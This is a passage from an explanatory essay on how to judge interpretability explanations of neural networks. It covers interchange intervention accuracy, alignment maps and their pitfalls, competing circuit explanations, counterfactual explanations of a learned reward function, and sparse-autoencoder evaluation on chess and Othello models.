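y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂)),

where y = 0 means "yes" and any larger value means "no".

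To test the first algorithm, we run the network on a source input, 1, 0, 0, 1, and record h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. We then run it on a base input, 1, 1, 0, 0, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. The other two units keep their value of 0, so d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and y = 0.01. The network now outputs "no", although it outputs "yes" for both inputs without the overwriting. This procedure is an interchange intervention.

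The first algorithm gives the same result, because comparing "the first pair doesn't match" from the source with "the second pair matches" from the base gives "no". If h₁ and h₂ instead stored the first number, as in the second algorithm, the swap would have replaced a 1 with a 1, and the answer would have stayed "yes". This single swap therefore rules out the second algorithm, at least for these two units.

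Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (pairs of base and source with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs of base and source).

The 16 inputs make 256 pairs. For h₁ and h₂, the first algorithm has an IIA of 100%. The second has an IIA of 50%, because it agrees with the network only when the base and the source have the same second number. Larger networks have too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

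### Alignment maps

Trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on hierarchical equality and found no group of units that behaved like the algorithm's variables. But when they rotated the space of activations, they found directions that behaved like those variables.

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of the same length. To perform a swap, we apply φ to the activations for the base and the source, exchange the entries that are supposed to hold the variable, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust φ so that the network's output matches the algorithm's on as many swaps as possible.

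A good score may therefore arise because the network contains the algorithm's variable, or because φ is flexible enough to produce the right outputs without it.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

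- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one unit and still have a spare unit in every layer.
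- The network solves the task.

(The hand-built network fails the second condition, because it has the same activations whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1.)

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. For each layer, it starts with the activations possible before any swap there. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can map each activation to a list of numbers that appear in no other list. Any single entry then identifies everything the network has computed so far, and we can use it to look up the value of any of the algorithm's variables.

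A swap produces a list with one entry from the source and the rest from the base. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. We can tell from the mixture what both inputs were, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. We then choose unused activations that make the network produce that output, and have φ⁻¹ send the mixture to them. If we do this for every mixture, the IIA is 100%.

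φ performs all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the output φ selects. In Günther and colleagues' terms, if a reader already knows that a network meets the five conditions, learning that it implements the algorithm doesn't rule out any other network that meets them.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and this map is an enormous lookup table that nobody could learn from a limited sample. Sutter and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training three-layer networks on a version of hierarchical equality in which each of the four objects is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the IIA of the pair-matching algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer used those variables there. With non-linear maps, which were small invertible neural networks, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer.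 Non-linear maps even gave an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about equality.

The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with all the maps, but the group's further experiments suggest that the maps were too small. The first object seems to be recoverable from the network's activations, so a larger map might have aligned this algorithm too. The result therefore may not show that the test can still reject a wrong algorithm.

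The second task is indirect object identification in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The group tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

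Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved an IIA of 100% on models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had near-perfect scores at every stage. If we use the random network as a baseline, as one would for a simulatability gain, the near-perfect score on the trained model tells us nothing. (Automated interpretability scores can also be misleadingly high for random networks.)

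The theorem doesn't cover these random models, since they can't do the task. But a swap passes the activations through φ, and a flexible φ can apparently supply the ability that the model lacks.

A linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can be used to find any algorithm in any network. Some networks seem to store information non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of an activation vector, where a linear map can't recover it. But Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.

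### Many explanations of one network

Even without a flexible map, a network can match several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit, consistent with the unit's activations and with the gates before it. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.

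They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could hold their variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 placements in the network reaching an IIA of 100%. In a second network of the same design, 4 of the 56 XOR formulas they tried fitted perfectly.

One unit in the second network shows how this can happen. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. To read it as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold above which the activation counts as 1. With a threshold of −0.003, the unit outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a threshold of 0.321, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. Each choice leads to different gates in the next layer, and this circuit has 24 valid interpretations in total.

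Some of this ambiguity comes from insisting on logic gates. If we let the unit have three values, we could say it counts how many inputs are 1, which covers both interpretations. But we still wouldn't know which of the many perfect circuits to prefer.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

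These are toy networks, but alternative circuits also appear in larger models with harder tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, examined its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

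How much this matters depends on whether the alternative circuits perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with different structures perform identical functions, so a reader might learn much the same from any of them. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make, found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, what the reader learns depends partly on the analyst's choices. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out that current benchmarks hide the problem because they score a circuit by its similarity to one correct answer, or reward the smallest circuit that works. It also expresses doubt that the toy networks' circuits are similar enough to those in language models for the result to apply directly.

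### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's construction then fails, because a linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. Another reason for the restriction is that later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. However, the scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

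*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The model outputs the verb "is" when a second quantity, n, is negative and "are" when n is positive. Gender has no effect on n, which is −1 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter".

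Suppose we use an invertible linear map to define new coordinates u = g and w = n − g. The base sentence about the man has u = −1 and w = 0, and the source sentence about the woman has u = +1. If we swap in the source's u and convert back, we get g = 1 and n = w + g = 1, so the model continues with "are". The connection between gender and the verb exists only in the map, which reads one direction in the activations and changes them along another, so the swap wrongly suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women. The 2026 paper calls the result a parasite feature.

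The paper proves that an invertible linear map can create such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. A similar theorem with stricter conditions applies to rotations. In experiments with the language model Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to make a subject's gender control the verb's number.

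The gender example is harmless because nobody would believe that English works like this. The paper's second example is more worrying because it concerns an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use an internal variable that records whether to carry a one to the tens. If so, swapping in this variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations didn't find such a variable, but searching with the slightly more flexible map did.

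Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions that the map had found. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, down from 99.1%. Deleting two random directions made no difference on average. The model therefore hardly relied on the carry variable, even though the variable was good enough to control the answer. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The model may still have a real carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

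A plot can help identify parasite features. The researchers moved the activations to many points in the plane they had found with the map and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the two parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

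But the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and the paper doesn't formally define causal independence. One of the two signs it suggests is that the directions represent unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, but judging whether concepts are unrelated requires knowledge of the domain.

### Accuracy, complexity and further tests

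Another response is to allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps were enough to align the language model with the name-order algorithm, which suggests that the complexity of the map required is evidence about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. It notes that researchers never settled the same question about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. One could measure the map's complexity in bits and add it to the total, as in surprise accounting, but the number of bits would depend on a reference class.

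Simplicity doesn't make explanations unique either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by largely the same group as the XOR study, gives a minimal example. A system copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output always equals X, even if we delete one of the units by setting it to 0. A alone and B alone are therefore both perfect circuits, and they are the same size.

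We can settle the matter with a further test, by setting A to 0 while X is 1. In the full system, B is still 1, so the output stays 1, but in the circuit that contains only A, the output falls to 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when we set B to 0 instead, so only the circuit with both units behaves like the full system. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend validating an explanation with several complementary criteria and giving causal reasons for whatever it leaves out.

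An explanation can also be tested on new inputs. "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports low IIA for a non-linear map trained on sentences with some names and tested on sentences with others. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. This test can expose a map that works only for the inputs it was trained on, but somebody has to decide which differences between inputs shouldn't matter. Here, we know that the order of the names should matter and the names themselves shouldn't only because we already understand the task.

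Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They compare the result to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement almost any computation. They reply that implementation is a minimal condition, since a network can implement an algorithm that explains little about it. A good explanation also has to predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and perhaps after further training. For example, if a model has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two others, that method should work for Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on such variations.

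This brings the causal view closer to simulatability, but a causal explanation can also help someone control the model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that if an explanation is good enough for prediction and control, it may not matter that others are equally good. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to steer a model can use any explanation that works, but that isn't enough for finding out which algorithm the model runs, because the XOR explanations disagree about the algorithm.

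None of these replies gives a general rule for choosing the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that "it must be decided on a case-by-case basis". They suggest linear maps for features that there is reason to think are linear, and some trade-off between accuracy and complexity for the rest. Geiger and colleagues also expect that the right restrictions may differ markedly between tasks and between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks.

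## Using hand-chosen features to judge explanations of a learned reward function

If choosing an alignment map takes knowledge of the case anyway, we could use that knowledge more directly by asking people who know the domain which facts matter. We could then score an explanation by how well it teaches a reader to predict the model's output from those facts.

A good argument for hand-chosen features is that people who know the domain can check them. A fire officer knows that a rescue robot's reward should depend on how many people it saves and hardly at all on which corner it stands in, and anyone in the fire service can read a list of features and object to it. The general measures need such knowledge too, but it enters through a technical choice, such as a background class or a reference class, that the fire officer can't check.

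Scoring an explanation against features is also practical, because it requires only the model's outputs, a program that calculates the features, and a reader. Compact proofs and counts of surprise, by contrast, have worked only on very small networks. The result also helps the designer decide what to examine next, for example when readers can't work out how the reward depends on the fire extinguisher.

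The recipe has five steps:

1. People who know the domain choose a feature map.
2. A program turns every case in the explanations into a list of features and pairs it with the model's output.
3. A reader learns from these lists.
4. The reader predicts the model's output for new cases, also given as lists of features, and gets a score for how well the predictions agree with the model.
5. The same kind of reader repeats the exercise with a baseline, such as random explanations, and the difference in score measures how informative the explanation is.

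This is a simulatability test in which the reader sees every case through the feature map.

### A reward function learned from rescues

Wehner and colleagues used this method in a study they presented at a workshop in October 2024. Their test case is a simulated burning building on a six-by-six grid. A player has 75 steps to rescue seven people by standing next to each one and interacting with them. One corner holds a fire extinguisher, which the player uses by standing on it. The intended reward is +10 for each person saved and +1 for each step spent on the extinguisher.

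The researchers trained a player on this reward and recorded 1,000 runs as demonstrations. They then used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the demonstrations alone. This method trains a reward function to distinguish the demonstrations from a second player's behaviour, while training the second player to get high rewards from that function. The learned reward function is a neural network that scores each step of a run. It is worth explaining because it can differ from the intended reward in unnoticed ways.

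Each explanation consists of two short trajectories and the average reward per step that the network gives to each. Both trajectories start from the same situation, but the player acts differently in each. Wehner and colleagues give the example of a car that gets +4 for driving straight and would have got +2 for swerving. A user could guess that the reward function penalises swerving, or perhaps getting close to the other lane. The user can't tell which from one pair, so they need many.

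There are countless ways to act differently, and the researchers compared three methods for choosing one:

- Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimisation searches a tree of possible actions for the pair that scores best on six quality criteria. It takes about 15 seconds per explanation.
- Deviate and Continue makes three moves that depart from the original run, then lets the trained player carry on. It tries this from every point in the run and keeps the pair that scores best on the same criteria, in about 5 seconds.
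- The random method picks a starting point and actions at random, and serves as the baseline.

The 46 features describe a whole trajectory. They include the number of people saved, the steps spent on the extinguisher, the average distance to the nearest person, how often the player could have saved someone but didn't, and the time spent in each quarter of the building.

The reader is a four-layer neural network trained on 800 explanations from one of the methods. It learns two tasks at once. In the single task, it predicts the average reward of each trajectory, and in the contrastive task, it predicts the difference between the two averages. The researchers included the contrastive task because people learn from counterfactuals partly by comparing them to what happened.

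### Scoring the reader

The score is the Pearson correlation between the reader's predictions p and the actual rewards r:

corr(p, r) = cov(p, r) / (sd(p) × sd(r)).

It is 1 if the predictions rise in a straight line with the rewards, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. This suits rewards because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Suppose the reader predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three trajectories with rewards of 12, 14 and 16. The predictions are far too low, but the reader has learned everything that matters for choosing between the trajectories, and the correlation is 1. (Adding a constant is harmless here because every run lasts 75 steps. If runs could end early, an extra +1 per step would be a reason to keep going.)

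The 2024 paper shows most of the results as plots. The exact figures are in the thesis behind it, by Wehner (2023), *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*. They are averages over ten readers for each method, tested on 600 new explanations, 200 from each method:

| Method that produced the explanations | Single task | Contrastive task |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimisation | 0.60 | 0.59 |
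| Deviate and Continue | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The explanations chosen by search were clearly more informative for this reader than random ones. But the reader still missed much of what the reward function does, since a correlation of 0.60 means that the predictions, even after the best rescaling, account for only 36% of the variation in rewards.

The choice of test cases made a large difference. When Wehner tested readers only on new explanations from the method they had learned from, the correlations were around 0.95 and the methods did not differ significantly. The ranking appears only when readers face other kinds of trajectories. I expect users to face such trajectories too, so the mixed test seems better, but somebody has to decide what goes into the mixture.

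The high scores on familiar explanations also help explain the low ones. Wehner and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the low scores: too few examples, information lost in the features, situations the explanations never covered, and a noisy reward function. If the features had lost most of the relevant information, or the rewards were mostly noise, no reader should have reached 0.95 on any test set. Poor coverage therefore seems the most likely main cause, although a fact that no feature captures could matter in some kinds of situation and not in others.

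The random baseline is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Its explanations started on average at step 43 of 75, compared to step 21 for the other two methods. Fewer people are left to rescue that late in a trajectory, so less happens that could affect the reward. The study also has no baseline of single trajectories with their rewards. A network can learn from any set of labelled examples, so we can't tell how much the contrasting pairs helped. Varying the relative importance of the two tasks during training, from 1:8 to 40:1, made no clear difference to either score.

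The ranking also depends on which model is given the explanations. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a linear model, which can only add up weighted features, Deviate and Continue produced the most informative explanations on both tasks. The linear models did poorly, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.4 in the 2024 paper, so this is weak evidence about which method is better.

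### Which quality criteria helped

The two search methods look for pairs that score well on a weighted sum of six criteria, which the researchers took from earlier work on counterfactual explanations. To find out which criteria matter, they drew 30 sets of weights at random, generated 1,000 explanations with each set, and trained readers on them. They then checked whether explanations were more informative when a criterion had more weight. The table gives the results for Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimisation. Its last two columns show the weights that produced the best and worst scores on the contrastive task.

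| Criterion | What it favours | Correlation with informativeness | Weight in best set | Weight in worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards | Strongest | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Proximity | Two similar trajectories | Moderate | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Moderate | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| State importance | Starting where the player strongly prefers some actions | Moderate | 0.53 | 0.94 |
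| Realisticness | A counterfactual with a high reward, as a trained player would achieve | Moderate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | Near zero or negative | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Validity did best by both measures. Wehner and colleagues suggest that larger differences in reward give a neural network more to learn from.

The results for sparsity are mixed. Across the 30 sets of weights, giving sparsity more weight did not make explanations more informative, and may have made them less so, yet the best set gave it a high weight. The researchers say this could be due to chance, which is plausible because the worst set gave sparsity almost as much weight. With Deviate and Continue, the best set gave sparsity more weight than the worst set did for the contrastive task, but less for the single task. Thirty random combinations of six weights are too few to establish whether favoring sparsity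 makes explanations more informative.

Even a clear result with a neural network might not apply to people. The network can adjust to 46 features at once, but a person can compare only a few things at a time, so short trajectories may well help people even when they don't help the network. The researchers therefore propose a calibration phase, in which each new kind of reader is given explanations made with different weights, and the weights whose explanations they learn most from are kept.

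### What happens when a feature is missing

Suppose a learned reward function gives +10 for each rescue but −1 for each step on the extinguisher, although its designers wanted +1. An explanation shows trajectories A and B with their total rewards, and the reader must then predict the reward for trajectory C.

| Trajectory | People rescued | Steps on extinguisher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 |
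| B | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| C (new) | 1 | 6 | 4 |

With both features, the reader sees that A and B have the same number of rescues and that four steps on the extinguisher coincide with a loss of 4. If each step loses the same amount, C should get 10 − 6 = 4, which is correct.

Without the extinguisher in the feature map, A and B both become "one person rescued", though their rewards are still 10 and 6. The reader's best guess for any trajectory with one rescue is the average, 8, which gives a squared error of 4. A baseline reader who knows the two rewards but nothing about the trajectories would also guess 8. The explanation therefore scores no better than the baseline and counts as uninformative.

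The explanation is unchanged and still shows the designers where the reward function has gone wrong, and a person who looked at the two trajectories might notice the error. A pair that differed only in the number of rescues would get a better score, although it would show the designers only what they had intended. If the designers used the score to calibrate their method, they would end up with more pairs about rescues and fewer about the extinguisher.

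The real study contains some evidence of this effect. Wehner trained a linear reader on different numbers of the 46 features, keeping the most useful ones each time, and measured its mean squared error on new explanations:

| Features used | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.469 | 0.360 | 0.237 | 0.216 | 0.217 |

A researcher who had stopped at the ten best features would have found more than twice the error with the same explanations. The last few features made no difference, so more of the same kind would probably not have helped. But the experiment can't reveal whether a feature nobody thought of is missing. The learned reward function often gave different rewards to apparently similar situations, which the researchers describe as noise. Some of it might reflect a fact that wasn't on the list, since A and B also look like noise once the extinguisher is gone.

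The researchers and a few informal test subjects also looked at the explanations directly. They noticed that the function sometimes gave no positive reward for using the extinguisher, and that it often gave higher rewards when the player stood on top of a person, even though this had no apparent benefit. The feature list happens to cover both, because it counts steps on the extinguisher and steps at distance zero from the nearest person. A less thorough list could easily have left out the second, since few people would expect a rescue robot's reward to depend on standing on someone.

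### Limits of the study

Wehner and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. It had no human readers, so the results don't show that the explanations inform people. It covers one learned reward function in one small environment, and its features would have to be rewritten for any other. Nobody could study 800 explanations, although people may need far fewer examples than a neural network does.

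The method also needs a player already trained on the reward function, both to supply the original trajectories and to guide the search for alternatives. Wehner points out that this is a problem if a bad reward function could lead to dangerous behaviour, because one would want to inspect the reward function before training anything on it.

The thesis proposes a user study to fill the largest gap. One group would see contrasting pairs, and another would see twice as many single trajectories, a baseline the original experiment lacked. Participants could then predict rewards, look for a planted flaw, or identify which of several reward functions they had learned about. Researchers could also measure whether participants gave better demonstrations afterwards.

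### Later work on explaining reward models

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning researchers had so far applied counterfactual explanations of this kind only to simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Most of the newer work on explaining rewards concerns language models, which developers train partly with reward models. These networks score a response to a prompt and should give higher scores to responses that people prefer.

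*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) also uses a hand-made list, but to produce explanations instead of judging them. The list has 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the preferred response to make it worse or the rejected response to make it better. The researchers measure the reward model's sensitivity to the attribute by the share of comparisons in which its preference then changes.

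The evaluation measures how often the method finds a counterfactual, how close the rewrites stay to the originals and how varied they are. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets and 33% on a third, while two simpler methods never exceeded 26%. None of this measures whether a reader learns anything. However, one result could be checked against how the models were trained. On data about harmful requests, one of the three reward models stood out for its sensitivity to harmlessness, and it was the only one that had been trained on those data.

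A fixed list can also miss flaws in a reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five good reward models and found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. They also found that the models favoured the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of answers, neither of which is among the 15 attributes.

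An alternative to listing features by hand is to learn them with a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, which lets users trace each score to a small number of learned features.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace hand-chosen features with descriptions written by a language model, arguing that preset attributes are too coarse and can't reveal preferences that nobody anticipated. They train the model to compare two responses and describe, in its own words, behaviours that might have earned one of them a higher reward. To test a description, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-reward response and removes it from the higher-reward one. The description passes if the lower reward rises and the higher one falls. Descriptions that pass then serve as good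 examples in further training.

For one reward model, 48% of the descriptions from the best version passed, compared to 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for Jiang and colleagues' attributes. This is a real test on new responses, though it checks only the direction of the change. He and colleagues also report that the descriptions predict the reward model's preference 92% of the time. This is less impressive because the prediction is about the same two responses the description covers, and the explaining model had already been given the winner, so a description could do well by restating which response won.

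They also used the descriptions to repair reward models. For one model, they identified six superficial behaviours it seemed to reward, such as padding an answer or restating the user's details. They added these behaviours to bad responses and trained the model to keep preferring the good ones. The model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for about 2.5 points of the gain. The test still involves a list of hand-chosen features, because its designers chose the categories it sorts tricks into, such as sycophancy and style.

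*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found in an online study that people judged changes to an agent more accurately after seeing side-by-side demonstrations chosen for their salient contrasts. This is some evidence for teaching with contrasts, but the study concerned the agent's behavior, not its reward function.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, come closer to the last measure in Wehner's proposal, which was whether people give better demonstrations after an explanation. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup. In the researchers' model, the probability of a demonstration τ is

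P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much it matters to the person, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θᵢ is. The robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, and tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

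In a study with a real robot arm, people who got such explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who got no guidance or only watched the robot. The researchers measured how well the robot then recovered the intended reward, so nobody had to predict anything. But they assume that the robot starts with a list of the relevant features, and it will never ask about a feature that isn't on the list, such as distance to the laptop.

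## Using game positions and expert criteria to judge explanations

People who write a feature map by hand can forget something. A board game reduces this risk because its rules determine which facts matter. In chess, the position of every piece, plus a few details such as whether a player may still castle, determines which moves are legal. A simple program can work out the position from the moves played, so researchers can check an explanation of a chess-playing network's activations against the actual board.

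*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to grade sparse autoencoders. Researchers had mostly relied on reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody has a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find in an ordinary language model.

### Board-state properties

The group worked with two small language models that earlier researchers had trained only on lists of moves. The chess model learned from 16 million human games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and turn over any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Neither model receives the board as input, but linear probes trained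 to predict the true board can recover almost the whole position from the activations.

The feature map consists of board-state properties. Each is a function g that takes a board and returns 1 if a statement about it, such as "there is a white knight on f3", is true and 0 if it is false. Piece positions give 768 properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello. For chess, the group added a second list of strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check or there is a pin on the board. They chose these based on their own knowledge of the game and earlier research on AlphaZero.

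Each unit of the autoencoder also has to become a yes-or-no signal. A unit counts as "on" if its activation exceeds some fraction t of the highest value it reaches in the data. The F1 score then measures how well the unit detects a property:

F1 = 2 × (positions where the unit is on and g is true) / (positions where the unit is on + positions where g is true).

A perfect detector scores 1. Coverage takes the best unit for each property and averages over the list of properties G:

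coverage = (1/|G|) Σ over g in G of max over i and t of F1(unit i at threshold t, g).

Board reconstruction uses many units together. The group first goes through 1,000 games and finds, for each property, every unit with a precision of at least 0.95, which means that the property is true at least 95% of the time when the unit is on. They then rebuild the boards from another 1,000 games with the rule

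rebuilt g = 1 if any of these units is on, and 0 otherwise.

The reconstruction score is the F1 score between the rebuilt board and the true one, averaged over the test positions.

Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions and three units respond to it. Units A and B are never on at the same time.

| Unit | Positions where it is on | Of these, knight on f3 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
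| A | 40 | 39 | 0.975 | 78/140 = 0.56 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 60/130 = 0.46 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 0.78 | 140/190 = 0.74 |

Coverage for this property is 0.74, which comes from unit C. Reconstruction does not use C because its precision is too low, and instead predicts a knight on f3 whenever A or B is on. It makes this prediction in 70 positions and is right in 69 of them, so the F1 score for this square would be 138/170 = 0.81. A and B might each detect a common arrangement of pieces that includes the knight. Together they detect the knight more reliably than C does, although neither is a good knight detector alone.

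### Probes and untrained networks

The group trained over 500 autoencoders for each game. The table gives their best scores for the positions of pieces and, for comparison, the scores of linear probes and of autoencoders trained on a network with random weights.

| Game and measure | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
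| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random networks are reassuring, since some alignment maps and automated interpretability scores do well even on networks that have learned nothing. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many units detect combinations such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3", like A and B in the example. The probes do better still, so the autoencoders must miss some of what the networks represent. (An appendix gives lower chess scores for what seems to be the same measurement, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, with no explanation of the difference.)

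The new measures also detect differences that the old ones miss. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 units looked equally good on sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction.

For strategic facts, the comparison with a random network changes the picture considerably:

| Chess property | Probe, trained network | Reconstruction, trained | Coverage, trained | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, random |
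|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The reconstruction score of 0.97 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.95 that a random network gets. Players tend to lose their queens late in the game, so the move number alone is a good guide to whether a queen is still on the board. The low scores for forks are hard to interpret because even the probe reaches only 0.68. The chess model may not represent forks in a linear form, or at all, so the low scores don't necessarily show a flaw in the autoencoder.

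The same problem affects pieces that haven't moved. The group doesn't score pieces on their starting squares, because anyone who knows that the game has just begun can guess where they are. When they did include these pieces, the reconstruction score of an autoencoder trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52. So even when the board is fully known, someone has to decide which facts are too easy to guess to be included in the score.

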